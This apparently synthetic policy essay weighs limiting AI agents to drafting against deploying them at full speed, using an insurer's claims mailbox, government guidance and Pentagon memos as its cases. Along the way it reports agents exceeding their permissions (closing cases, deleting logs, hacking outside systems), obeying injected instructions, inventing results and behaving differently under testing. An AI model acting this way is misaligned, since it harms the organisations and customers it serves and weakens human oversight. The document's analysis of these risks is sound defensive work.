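# Limiting AI agents to low-stakes drafting or deploying them at full speed under competitive pressure

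## Agents that draft, agents that act, and the choice between them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses steps and uses software tools to pursue a goal. A chatbot only answers questions, whereas an agent told to deal with the morning's email opens the mailbox, looks things up, writes replies and, if its owner allows it, sends them. Organisations now have to decide how much of this work to give agents while the technical and organisational controls that limit, monitor, stop or undo agents' actions are still immature. One policy restricts agents to reading, summarising and drafting, and leaves every step with outside effects to a person. The opposite policy lets agents do the work themselves now, because competitors are already letting theirs do it.

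Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Under the definition above, a system that only reads and drafts is still an agent if it chooses its own steps.

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Tools connect the model to other systems, such as a mailbox, a customer database, a payment system or a web browser. Memory holds what the agent has found so far, and sometimes notes from earlier jobs. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and on what terms. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes products in which a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask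 before it invites anyone to a meeting.

These parts run in a loop. The model plans a step, requests a tool, receives the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this until the job is done or it needs a person. Ordinary software checks each request against the permissions, runs it and returns the result as text, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. A limit in that software therefore holds whatever the model writes. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, recommend placing limits there so that the tool rejects a forbidden call before it has any outside effect.

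The loop also creates the best-known weakness of agents. Instructions and material both reach the model as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to get the agent to follow them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. Testers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks or tested scenarios in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

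Much of the response relies on two old ideas from computer security and office management. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Human approval means a person accepts or refuses a draft or proposed action before it takes effect.

### The claims mailbox

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to manage its claims mailbox. A customer writes that a burst pipe has ruined the kitchen floor and attaches a plumber's invoice. The agent could handle the whole claim, from reading the email to issuing the payment. Under a drafting-only rule, it could only read, summarise and write drafts, and a person would take every action that changes anything outside the draft, including the payment.

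| Step | Who does it under a drafting-only rule | What a mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email and invoice, look up the policy | Agent | Later steps inherit the misreading |
| Summarise the claim for a handler | Agent | The handler may decide on false facts |
| Draft a reply | Agent | The handler can correct it, if the handler notices |
| Send the reply | Person | Nobody can unsend it, and the customer may rely on it |
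| Update the claim record | Person | Staff can restore the old entry if the system kept it |
| Pay the claim | Person | The insurer has to recover the money |

An agent allowed to do the last three steps by itself is an acting agent. More generally, an acting agent may send, pay, delete, change records or run code without a person carrying out the step.

A draft can also be a payment form that the agent fills in and leaves pending for a handler to release. Safin and Balta call this write staging. The agent writes to a provisional layer, and the official record does not change until someone promotes the entry. Staging lets a drafting-only agent prepare nearly all of a job, but it also reduces the human's part to a click. Whether that click amounts to control depends on how carefully the person checks the entry first.

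### Reach, autonomy and stakes

People arguing about agents tend to treat three separate properties as one. Reach is what an agent can access. Autonomy is how much it does without asking. Stakes are how bad a mistake would be and how hard it would be to undo.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish reach, which they call agency, from autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little reach and a lot of autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but must constantly consult its user. Stakes are separate from both. As Safin and Balta point out, a workflow's designers decide whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can reverse it depends on the action itself.

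Whether an agent's action is reversible depends on more than the tool it uses. Safin and Balta classify automatic email as reversible in a public office where an agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit, since a colleague who receives the wrong document will notice. Anthropic, classifying what its customers' agents do, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both classifications are reasonable because the recipients differ.

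Drafting is not always safe. A clinic letter is a draft until a doctor signs it, but an error the doctor misses can hurt a patient. *Large language models and artificial intelligence for generating, simplifying, and enhancing outpatient clinic letters* (Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies and found that the accuracy of the information in AI-written letters ranged from 10% to 100%. In a simulation of orthopaedic clinics, the models added details nobody had supplied, including dates for removing a cast. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and the models were mostly versions of ChatGPT no later than GPT-4o, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

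Other hospital evidence points to the same kind of risk at lower rates. The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes in which 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records for Patients With Acute Poisoning* (2026) includes a human baseline. Raters put 3.1% of one model's records and 2% of another's in the high-harm range, compared with 0.8% of the physicians' own, with 256 records in each group. In all of this work, the harm depends on a person letting the draft through, so a drafting-only rule provides a chance to catch the error but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

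Acting can also be trivial. Suppose the insurer's agent sees that a customer has sent the same email twice and files the copy in a folder for duplicates. If the agent is wrong, a handler moves the email back, and the worst likely result is a delay. A strict drafting-only rule would still forbid this. Anthropic had Claude score groups of real agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and some that changed things scored lower for risk than some that only read data. Sending meeting reminders automatically scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user, which changes nothing, scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy.

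The line between drafting and acting is a rough proxy for what people care about, the stakes, but software can enforce it. An administrator can remove the send button from an agent's tools in a minute, whereas nobody can write a permission that reads "do nothing consequential". Feng and colleagues list reliably recognizing consequential actions among the open problems for agents that are supposed to stop and ask.

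### Five levels of user involvement

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user, and they treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still have to consult someone before every step. Applied to the claims mailbox, their five roles look like this:

1. **Operator.** The handler works the claim and calls on the agent for a summary or a suggested sentence.
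2. **Collaborator.** Handler and agent share the file, divide the tasks, and the handler can take over any piece of the agent's work.
3. **Consultant.** The agent runs the claim and asks for direction. The handler comments and requests changes but no longer edits the work directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent does everything and turns to the handler only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or reaches an action that needs sign-off.
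5. **Observer.** The handler can read a log of what the agent did. The one control left is an emergency off-switch.

Deployment at full speed belongs at the top of this scale, with the handler as an observer for ordinary claims and perhaps an approver for large ones. The drafting-only rule is harder to place because it doesn't limit how much the agent drafts. People who defend it usually picture the handler as an operator or collaborator who knows the claim and uses the agent for help. But the rule also allows an agent to finish four hundred email replies overnight for one handler to send before lunch. That handler is effectively an approver, except that the handler sends the replies instead of the agent.

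This matters because Feng and colleagues worry that users at the approver level may disengage and approve actions without properly reviewing them. They also argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed can carry much the same risk as one that needs none. If they are right, a drafting-only rule protects the insurer's customers to the extent that its handlers have the time and knowledge to disagree with a draft.

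Safin and Balta accept the five levels, with a milder top level at which the human monitor can still intervene, and they add a matching scale for reach. It runs from a model that works only on the text it is given, through local tools and read-only access, to writes that are easy to undo, and finally to payments and official records. They argue that a designer cannot set the two scales independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer mistakes a person will catch, so its reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably. A better model relaxes that constraint. On this account, capability changes how much autonomy is sensible but does not dictate it, and any fixed rule will need revisiting as models improve.

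### What agents' tools can do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Of the published tools, 50.6% only read data, 13.4% help the agent analyse or plan, and 36.0% change something outside the agent.

The pattern reverses when downloads are counted. Tools that change things account for 64.8% of downloads, and their monthly share rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove most of the rise. Payment tools are still a small category but are growing fast. The number of public servers (the packages in which developers publish agent tools) that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

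These numbers do not show that two-thirds of agents in offices are sending letters and paying bills. A download shows that someone installed a tool, not that an agent used it, and Stein could match download data to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The data also exclude companies' private tools. Software development and other IT work make up 90% of server downloads. The action category includes editing a file, so a tool that saves a draft letter could well be counted as acting.

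Anthropic studied use more directly by analyzing 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved somewhere, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The data covered only Anthropic's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls without access to any later review in customers' own systems.

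The two sets of figures are compatible because agents change things all the time, but mostly they change code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version. This is only limited reassurance for an insurer, whose agent would spend all day sending letters to customers and making payments. Those actions fall disproportionately in that 0.8%.

### Who chooses, and what they weigh

Protecting people from harm, keeping work productive and preserving institutional capacity can conflict. An agent that errs or obeys an attacker can harm the organisation, its customers and outsiders. Productivity suffers when finished work waits for a person. The loss of institutional capacity is the easiest to overlook. This capacity consists of the staff, skills, records, procedures and authority an organisation needs to supervise agents and to work without them. An insurer whose handlers have forgotten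 how to assess a claim cannot check its agent, whichever rule it has adopted.

An organisation can also give agents more authority in some tasks than in others, as the insurer Allianz does. In Australia, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents handle claims for food that spoiled in a power cut, typically worth under 500 Australian dollars. In under five minutes, they check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, work out the payout and write a summary. A person then makes the payment decision. In German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, with uncertain cases going to staff, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The Australian claims are small, so the size of the payment alone can hardly explain where the company wants a person to decide.

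Public agencies face the same choice with less freedom, because they owe citizens an account of their decisions. In *AI Insights* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tells staff who build their own agents to start with simple, predictable tasks and to get written approval before switching one on. It also says that no critical decision should be made without human expertise. Safin and Balta's design for the document-sorting office first had an expert confirm every dispatch. They dropped that check as the classifier grew more accurate, and in the live system only low-confidence items go to a person. This is a small case of graduated autonomy, which means widening an agent's permissions in steps as evidence of safe operation accumulates, and narrowing them after failures.

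A government has to choose both for its own departments and for everyone else. It can advise, as the security agencies of five allied countries did in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), or it can legislate. Unlike the insurer, which can restrict only its own agent and has to guess what its competitors will do with theirs, a government can restrict the agents of every insurer in its territory, though not those of insurers abroad.

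## The case for limiting agents to low-risk work until controls mature

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the main official statement of the case for restraint. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should not give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since an organisation can sometimes simplify the process or drop it.

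These are security agencies, and they base their case on what can go wrong. They do not estimate how much efficiency organisations would lose by following their advice.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into privilege (the access an agent holds), design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The privilege scenario concerns purchasing.

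A company lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid constant requests for permission, it gives the agent broad access to the finance systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only once, at launch. Over time, other agents start using the purchasing agent's output without checking it. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, which the company had rated as low-risk. Through that tool, the attacker can use everything the agent has access to, and sends the agent carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. The company takes longer to notice because no alert goes off and the logs show a trusted agent doing its job.

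Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a person without authority gets a program that has it to act on their behalf. Most of the mistakes in the story are ordinary management failures that a better model would not have corrected. The company granted too much access and never reviewed it. Under a drafting-only rule, the attacker's payment forms would have remained unapproved, but the attacker could still have used the agent to read the contracts.

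The design scenario closely resembles the claims mailbox. An agent sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions at start-up and reuses the result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Because this agent is poorly isolated from the others, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

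Behaviour risks can arise without a break-in. In the agencies' example, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs and nothing checks whether the insider is authorised to request that. Even without a malicious user, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

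Connecting agents to one another creates structural risk. Several agents might pass an unclear task back and forth until the strain makes parts of the system fail. Some might then invent results that others accept as true, and one might pick a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. No single bug would explain the collapse. Splitting work among agents also makes accountability harder. If planning, retrieval and execution agents each handle part of a payment that goes wrong, investigators may be unable to tell from scattered logs which part caused the error. An insurer with the same problem could not tell a customer why it had refused a claim.

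### The argument in four premises

The agencies don't set their reasoning out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Nobody can reliably predict how an agent will fail.
2. When it fails, the damage can spread faster than people can respond.
3. Some of the damage is permanent.
4. Waiting is reversible, because an organisation that holds an agent back today can deploy it later.

It follows that organisations should, for now, keep agents away from work in which a failure would be serious.

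The agencies support the first premise by pointing to the limits of testing. Existing evaluations of agent security can give different results after small changes in meaning, and they capture only part of the conditions of real use. The agencies conclude that this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". This supports their case but also complicates it, because an organisation that cannot validate an agent will struggle to show that a task is low-risk. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), more or less conceded this when he said that proving "low risk" actions to be low-risk still needs research, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The actions the NCSC ranks as lowest-risk often consist of advising a human, so limiting agents to them would be close to a drafting-only rule.

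The second premise also has official support. The British government expects that serious agent incidents could unfold faster than the emergencies its response mechanisms were built for, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. But operators can partly control how fast an agent acts. An insurer that caps its agent at twenty payments an hour makes this premise much less true of its own mailbox without improving the agent.

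The argument depends most on the third premise, that some of an agent's actions can't be undone. If an organisation could easily reverse anything an agent did, fast and unpredictable failures would be a nuisance, and the sensible policy would be to switch the agent on and learn from its errors. The case for holding back therefore applies mainly to actions that are hard to reverse. The insurer has a reason to keep its agent from paying claims and writing to customers unsupervised, but almost no reason to stop it filing duplicate emails.

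The fourth premise is the weakest, and the agencies don't state it. An insurer that waits a year can still deploy an agent, but it may not be able to win back customers who left for a faster competitor or quickly gain the experience that early users will have built up. A court faces less of this risk because it doesn't compete with other courts for criminal trials. Waiting still means delays for the people a court serves, but the court can resume where it left off. This may partly explain why some of the strictest rules on AI come from courts.

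### How much the agencies and Canada allow

The five-country guidance permits more than drafting. The agencies accept that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, and they recommend deploying agents in phases and increasing their autonomy gradually. They want a human to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions are high-impact.

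The guidance is, however, stricter about data than a drafting-only rule. A claims mailbox holds bank details and, when someone was hurt, medical reports. Taken literally, the limit to "non-sensitive tasks" would keep an agent out of that mailbox even if it only wrote summaries.

The agencies probably don't mean the one-sentence rule so literally. They discuss at length how to control high-stakes actions, and recommend that several agents and a person all approve them. That advice would be pointless if everyone obeyed the rule. The agencies also acknowledge at the outset that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The rule makes more sense as a default, with the rest of the guidance written for organisations that already give agents riskier work.

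The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to making drafting-only the starting point. It tells federal departments to consider agents only when they have defined the intended outcomes, set explicit limits on decisions, named who is accountable, and can test and manage the risks throughout the system's life. Where possible, an agent starts with permission to view and draft, and gets permission to send or update only for the steps that need it. A person confirms anything that changes a record, spends money or goes out to the public, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. Each agent also carries a visible label such as "draft only" and a short, plain-language list of what it can and cannot do.

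One of the guide's case studies shows how such a label can fail. A department intends an agent to draft replies and route cases. During a surge in demand, the agent starts closing cases because some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved, and some clients get incomplete service. The department had considered what the agent should do but overlooked the side effects of the agent's tools.

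In the guide's well-run version of the story, the agent has no permission to change a case's status, any attempt to close a case pauses the agent, and staff have already tested a way to reopen cases. Oddly, the agent still triggers closures, which staff catch and reverse. The Canadian officials don't seem to expect a restriction to hold by itself, which is presumably why they pair "bounded autonomy" with a second principle, "recoverability". This means a department assumes that an agent, a tool or a password will eventually be compromised, and designs the system so that staff can stop the agent and repair what it did.

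### Organisations that stop at drafts

Several public bodies have rules that come near to drafting-only. Hardly any of them draw the line exactly at the send button.

The judiciary of England and Wales distinguishes clerical uses of AI from legal research and analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising long texts and composing or prioritising emails as potentially useful. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges must always read the underlying documents and are personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name. The guidance also warns of "white text", instructions hidden in a document as white letters on a white background, which a model can read but a person cannot see. This is a form of prompt injection,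 and it can distort a summary as easily as an action.

The Gujarat High Court in India lets judges use AI to improve the language of a judgment or outline its structure, but forbids using it for the reasoning, the substance of an order, or anything to do with bail or sentencing (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). A breach counts as misconduct. The same policy allows AI to help schedule hearings and suggest how to share cases among judges, using anonymised data. The court therefore restricts some drafting more tightly than some administrative automation. This is sensible if the reasoning in a judgment is the decision, because a judge could sign a finished draft without having judged the case.

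In British healthcare, whether software drafts or acts can affect whether it is legally a medical device. Ambient voice technology listens to a consultation and writes it up. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the medicines regulator told hospitals that some products which only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are. Adding a function that orders blood tests may therefore bring a drafting product under device regulation. NHS England expects products to develop in that direction, and asks hospitals to review whether new functions change a product's legal status. Staff must also check the software's notes and letters before adding anything to a patient's record, according to NHS England's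 *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

NHS.net Connect's *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bars clinical uses and patient data for agents that health service staff build on its shared Microsoft system. By default, it also blocks triggers that would let an agent start on its own, such as the arrival of an email. Agents may still use tools with the permissions of the person who is signed in, but normally only after somebody has started them.

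Ministries tend to treat drafting as safe and regulate other uses. Staff at Australia's Department of Finance need not disclose routine AI drafting or summarising that a colleague has reviewed and approved, but they must disclose AI content that significantly influences a decision. In Britain, *AI Insights* gives the example of a justifiable ban on agents automatically sending reports to a group email address, because the sender cannot know who belongs to the group at any given moment. Australia has not confined its public service to drafts, though, even though its own security agency published the low-risk rule. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes official advice that accepts "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person watches the agent and can step in but does not approve each action.

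### What "mature" would have to mean

The agencies ask for restraint until practices and standards mature, but they set no threshold for maturity, give no date, and name no body that would decide. An insurer could therefore cite the guidance to justify either waiting indefinitely or declaring itself mature as soon as it has bought a monitoring product.

The NCSC's own summary of the joint guidance offers the closest thing to a test: an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. An organisation can check whether it is able to monitor and contain an agent, but understanding is harder. The same NCSC text, republished by New Business, describes the workings of the most advanced models as notoriously difficult to interpret, so every agent built on one would fail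 the test if it were read literally. The test is usable if "understand" means knowing everything the agent is able to do and being able to reconstruct what it did.

In fairness to the agencies, a fixed threshold might have become outdated quickly. By August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved, the NCSC had issued further, interim advice that supplied some of the missing detail. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. It similarly grades how far an agent's computing is separated from other work, up to dedicated hardware. It suggests running agents during office hours first, and at night and on weekends only once the controls have proved effective.

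Other parts of a threshold for letting agents do more exist, but none sets the level an agent must reach. The NCSC points to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, for baseline security. CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry, has begun accrediting firms that test systems built on language models, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The Government of Canada suggests three measures of whether the guardrails work: how long it takes to pause the agent, how long it takes to fix the damage, and how many cases it affected.

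A workable threshold would apply to one action in one setting, because agents will never mature for every action and setting at once. Suppose the insurer wants its agent to pay burst-pipe claims of up to £500. The pass marks below are illustrative, and another insurer could reasonably choose others.

| What the insurer has to show | Evidence | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare on ordinary claims | Trial on past claims, checked by handlers | No wrong payment in 3,000 claims |
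| Attacks fail | Accredited outside testers who adapt to the defences | No payment to a tester's account in two weeks of attempts |
| Losses have a ceiling | Limits built into the payment software | At most £5,000 paid before a person would notice |
| Staff can stop the agent | Unannounced drills, including nights if it runs at night | All payments halted within five minutes |
| Staff can repair the damage | Rehearsed recovery | Every affected customer identified within a day |
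| Someone can explain each payment | Logs the agent cannot alter, and a named owner | A reviewer can reconstruct any payment chosen at random |

The figure of 3,000 comes from a standard calculation. If the agent wrongly paid one claim in 1,000, its chance of handling 3,000 claims without an error would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A trial of that size with no wrong payments would therefore let the insurer say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At 400 claims a day, a rate just under that would still mean nearly three wrong payments a week, so the insurer also needs to know how often its handlers get a payment wrong. The calculation holds only if future claims resemble the ones in the trial. Attackers send atypical claims and keep trying until one works, so resistance to attack needs a separate test.

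The most an agent can lose is the number of payments it makes per hour, multiplied by the hours before anyone notices an error, multiplied by the largest payment allowed. An agent that pays ten claims a minute at £500 each, with an error that goes unnoticed for half an hour, can lose £150,000. Capped at twenty payments an hour, it can lose £5,000. The insurer could impose that cap today, but it cannot do much by itself about a model's weakness to prompt injection or the poor state of security evaluations, so it has to wait for developers and researchers to improve those. "Until controls mature" therefore covers both controls an organisation must wait for and controls it could put in place itself, and it has little excuse for delaying the latter.

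A pass should also expire. The Canadian guide calls for reassessing the risks whenever an agent's tools, data, permissions or scope change. A new version of the underlying model ought to count as such a change, since the old version handled the 3,000 clean claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still fits the risk they will tolerate. The person who signs off the result should work outside the claims department, because its managers have a backlog to clear.

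## The case for deploying agents at full speed

Four months before the five countries' security agencies advised keeping agents on low-risk work, the US military was told nearly the opposite. An AI strategy memorandum from the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, went to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

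Hegseth doesn't define "alignment." Among AI researchers, it means that a system reliably pursues the goals its developers and users intend, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean that every office has agreed. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* uses the researchers' sense. Under either meaning, commanders are to accept more mistakes to get the tools sooner.

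Hegseth estimates neither risk, but the sentence has a serious argument behind it. Nobody knows how to build a perfectly aligned agent, so waiting for one has no end date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitting that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". If alignment will stay imperfect for years whatever the Pentagon does, the useful comparison is between the harm an imperfect agent causes and the harm of doing without it.

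### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth sets up seven "pace-setting projects", two of them specifically about agents. Agent Network develops agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Enterprise Agents is a playbook for "rapid and secure" development and deployment of agents in administrative work. A third project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

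Hegseth requires suppliers to be able to get their newest models into use within 30 days of public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't written into law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a government network. Figures on usage and mission impact will largely decide which efforts keep their funding. Hegseth doesn't order a count of errors or incidents, so managers have good reason to deploy but little reason to report failures.

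The Navy adopted the same trade-off in July 2026. Its new strategy repeats the line about imperfect alignment and measures performance mainly by "mean time to effect", the time from capturing data to getting a result on the battlefield, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) calls for pushing "risk determinations to the lowest level". An AI War Council will pre-approve wartime changes to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The Navy also wants agents aboard warships that keep working when an enemy jams communications. This is perhaps the strongest case for autonomy in these plans, because an agent that has to ask headquarters can't act once the link is down.

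### GenAI.mil and what its users do

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026). By September it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained the growth by saying that staff had not known where to find AI tools or what they could use them for, and that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

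The official counts are hard to reconcile. Michael said 1.5 million people used AI every day, while the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, said 1.6 million had used the platform in its first six months. For both to be true, nearly everyone who had tried it would have to be a daily user. The number of agents is also unclear. The CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands" for those six months, but in early July its head, Cameron Stanley, put the figure at more than 100,000, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

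Whatever the true number, most of these agents seem to do what a drafting-only rule would allow. Executive Gov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* lists summarising action items and drafting award submissions as examples of what staff can build agents to do. Green's *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (2026) reports that as late as July, much of the military was still getting its first access to AI through simple chat windows. The growth of GenAI.mil is therefore good evidence that a huge organisation can adopt AI quickly once its leaders stop objecting, but it is little evidence of how agents behave when they are allowed to act.

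### A lead compounds

The case for speed consists of four arguments, each with its own premise. The first is that whoever starts early pulls further ahead. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, give the clearest account of how this could work, although they are warning against it. They describe how AI companies are handing their own research over to agents. Those companies lose more and more by holding back, because a process can run only as fast as its slowest stage.

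Suppose one of the insurer's claims takes ten steps of ten minutes each, and an agent can do any step almost instantly. Handing over the first step cuts the time from 100 minutes to 90, so claims move 11% faster. Handing over the ninth cuts it from 20 minutes to 10, so claims move twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With nine-tenths of the work automated, claims can never move more than ten times as fast as they did originally, however good the model gets.

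Human approval is usually the last step to be removed, so caution comes to cause the most delay there. Pistillo and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic, its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, such a session would finish five times as fast.

For a company that builds AI, faster research also produces better agents, which speed up research further. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage at that stage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Defence officials fear that a rival country could gain the same kind of lead. American experts think China may be six months or less behind in developing the most advanced models, according to a *New York Times* report retold in the *Hindustan Times*. With a lead that small, a year's pause looks reckless, but the lead is in building models, and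 American companies would go on building them even if the Pentagon were slow to use them.

This argument holds only if each round of faster work speeds up the next in a way that rivals can't copy. AI research may well meet that condition, but claims handling mostly doesn't, because paying Monday's claims quickly doesn't by itself speed up Tuesday's. Claims are also independent, so the insurer can add handlers to approve them in parallel, whereas a research team often has to see the result of one experiment before it can design the next. Human approval adds wages and some delay, but it doesn't limit how many claims the insurer can pay. Any lasting lead would have to come through customers or data, and whether rivals win those is a separate empirical question.

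### Attackers have agents too

An intruder's agent can try one weakness after another all night. If the defender's agent may only write a recommendation for someone to read in the morning, the response will come too late. An incident at OpenAI suggests how much slower human review can be than automated detection. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company's monitoring system flagged misbehaviour by one of its own agents within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after a person had taken over.

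MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber advisor, made the case for using AI in defence at a conference in October 2026. He argued that "bad actors might seek to do harm" whatever the rules are, so defenders need the advantage of the same technology. Agents can already break into outside systems. AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their own agents hacked other organisations without anyone intending it.

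In April 2026, Army Cyber Command began building agents for a handful of jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and it has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. The agents work on securing, defending and attacking networks. The National Security Agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos model on American military networks to find flaws before an enemy does. The Hindustan Times reports that a recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos altogether to "unilateral disarmament".

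Neither case is a full-speed deployment, though. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that all of its agents' work still has a human in the loop and that the command gives them more autonomy as they prove themselves. A finding from Mythos can go to an engineer, who fixes the flaw. These examples show why defenders want agents, but they don't establish that defenders should stop checking what the agents do.

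Project Griffin will be a better test. The Army wants its agents to detect intruders and respond automatically, and in October it was about to choose the first two companies from more than 100 submissions. One Army official warned that poorly secured agents would leave the Army more exposed than before, because an enemy could attack the agents themselves (Harper, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). The argument therefore holds only if a human check would come too late and the defending agent doesn't give attackers another way in.

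Much of this argument applies to an insurer. Suppose fraudsters' agents send it four hundred forged plumbers' invoices overnight. An agent that freezes suspicious payments at 3 a.m. would be useful, and a handler can release any payment it froze by mistake. The need for defence therefore justifies letting an agent stop payments without asking, but not letting it make them.

### Organisations learn by using agents

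The third argument is the most persuasive of the four, at least for an organisation that intends to use agents eventually. Deploying an agent shows how it handles the organisation's actual work, including situations its testers didn't think of.

*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), submitted to Congress, gives the example of Project Maven, which started in 2017 to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Its engineers guessed that AI could pick out the moments worth looking at. According to Stanley, they were right, but that wasn't enough, because the analysts were also juggling slides, fragmented systems and eight disconnected screens. The engineers learned how to fix this by working alongside the analysts and watching what they did, and could not have learned it from a better score on a video benchmark.

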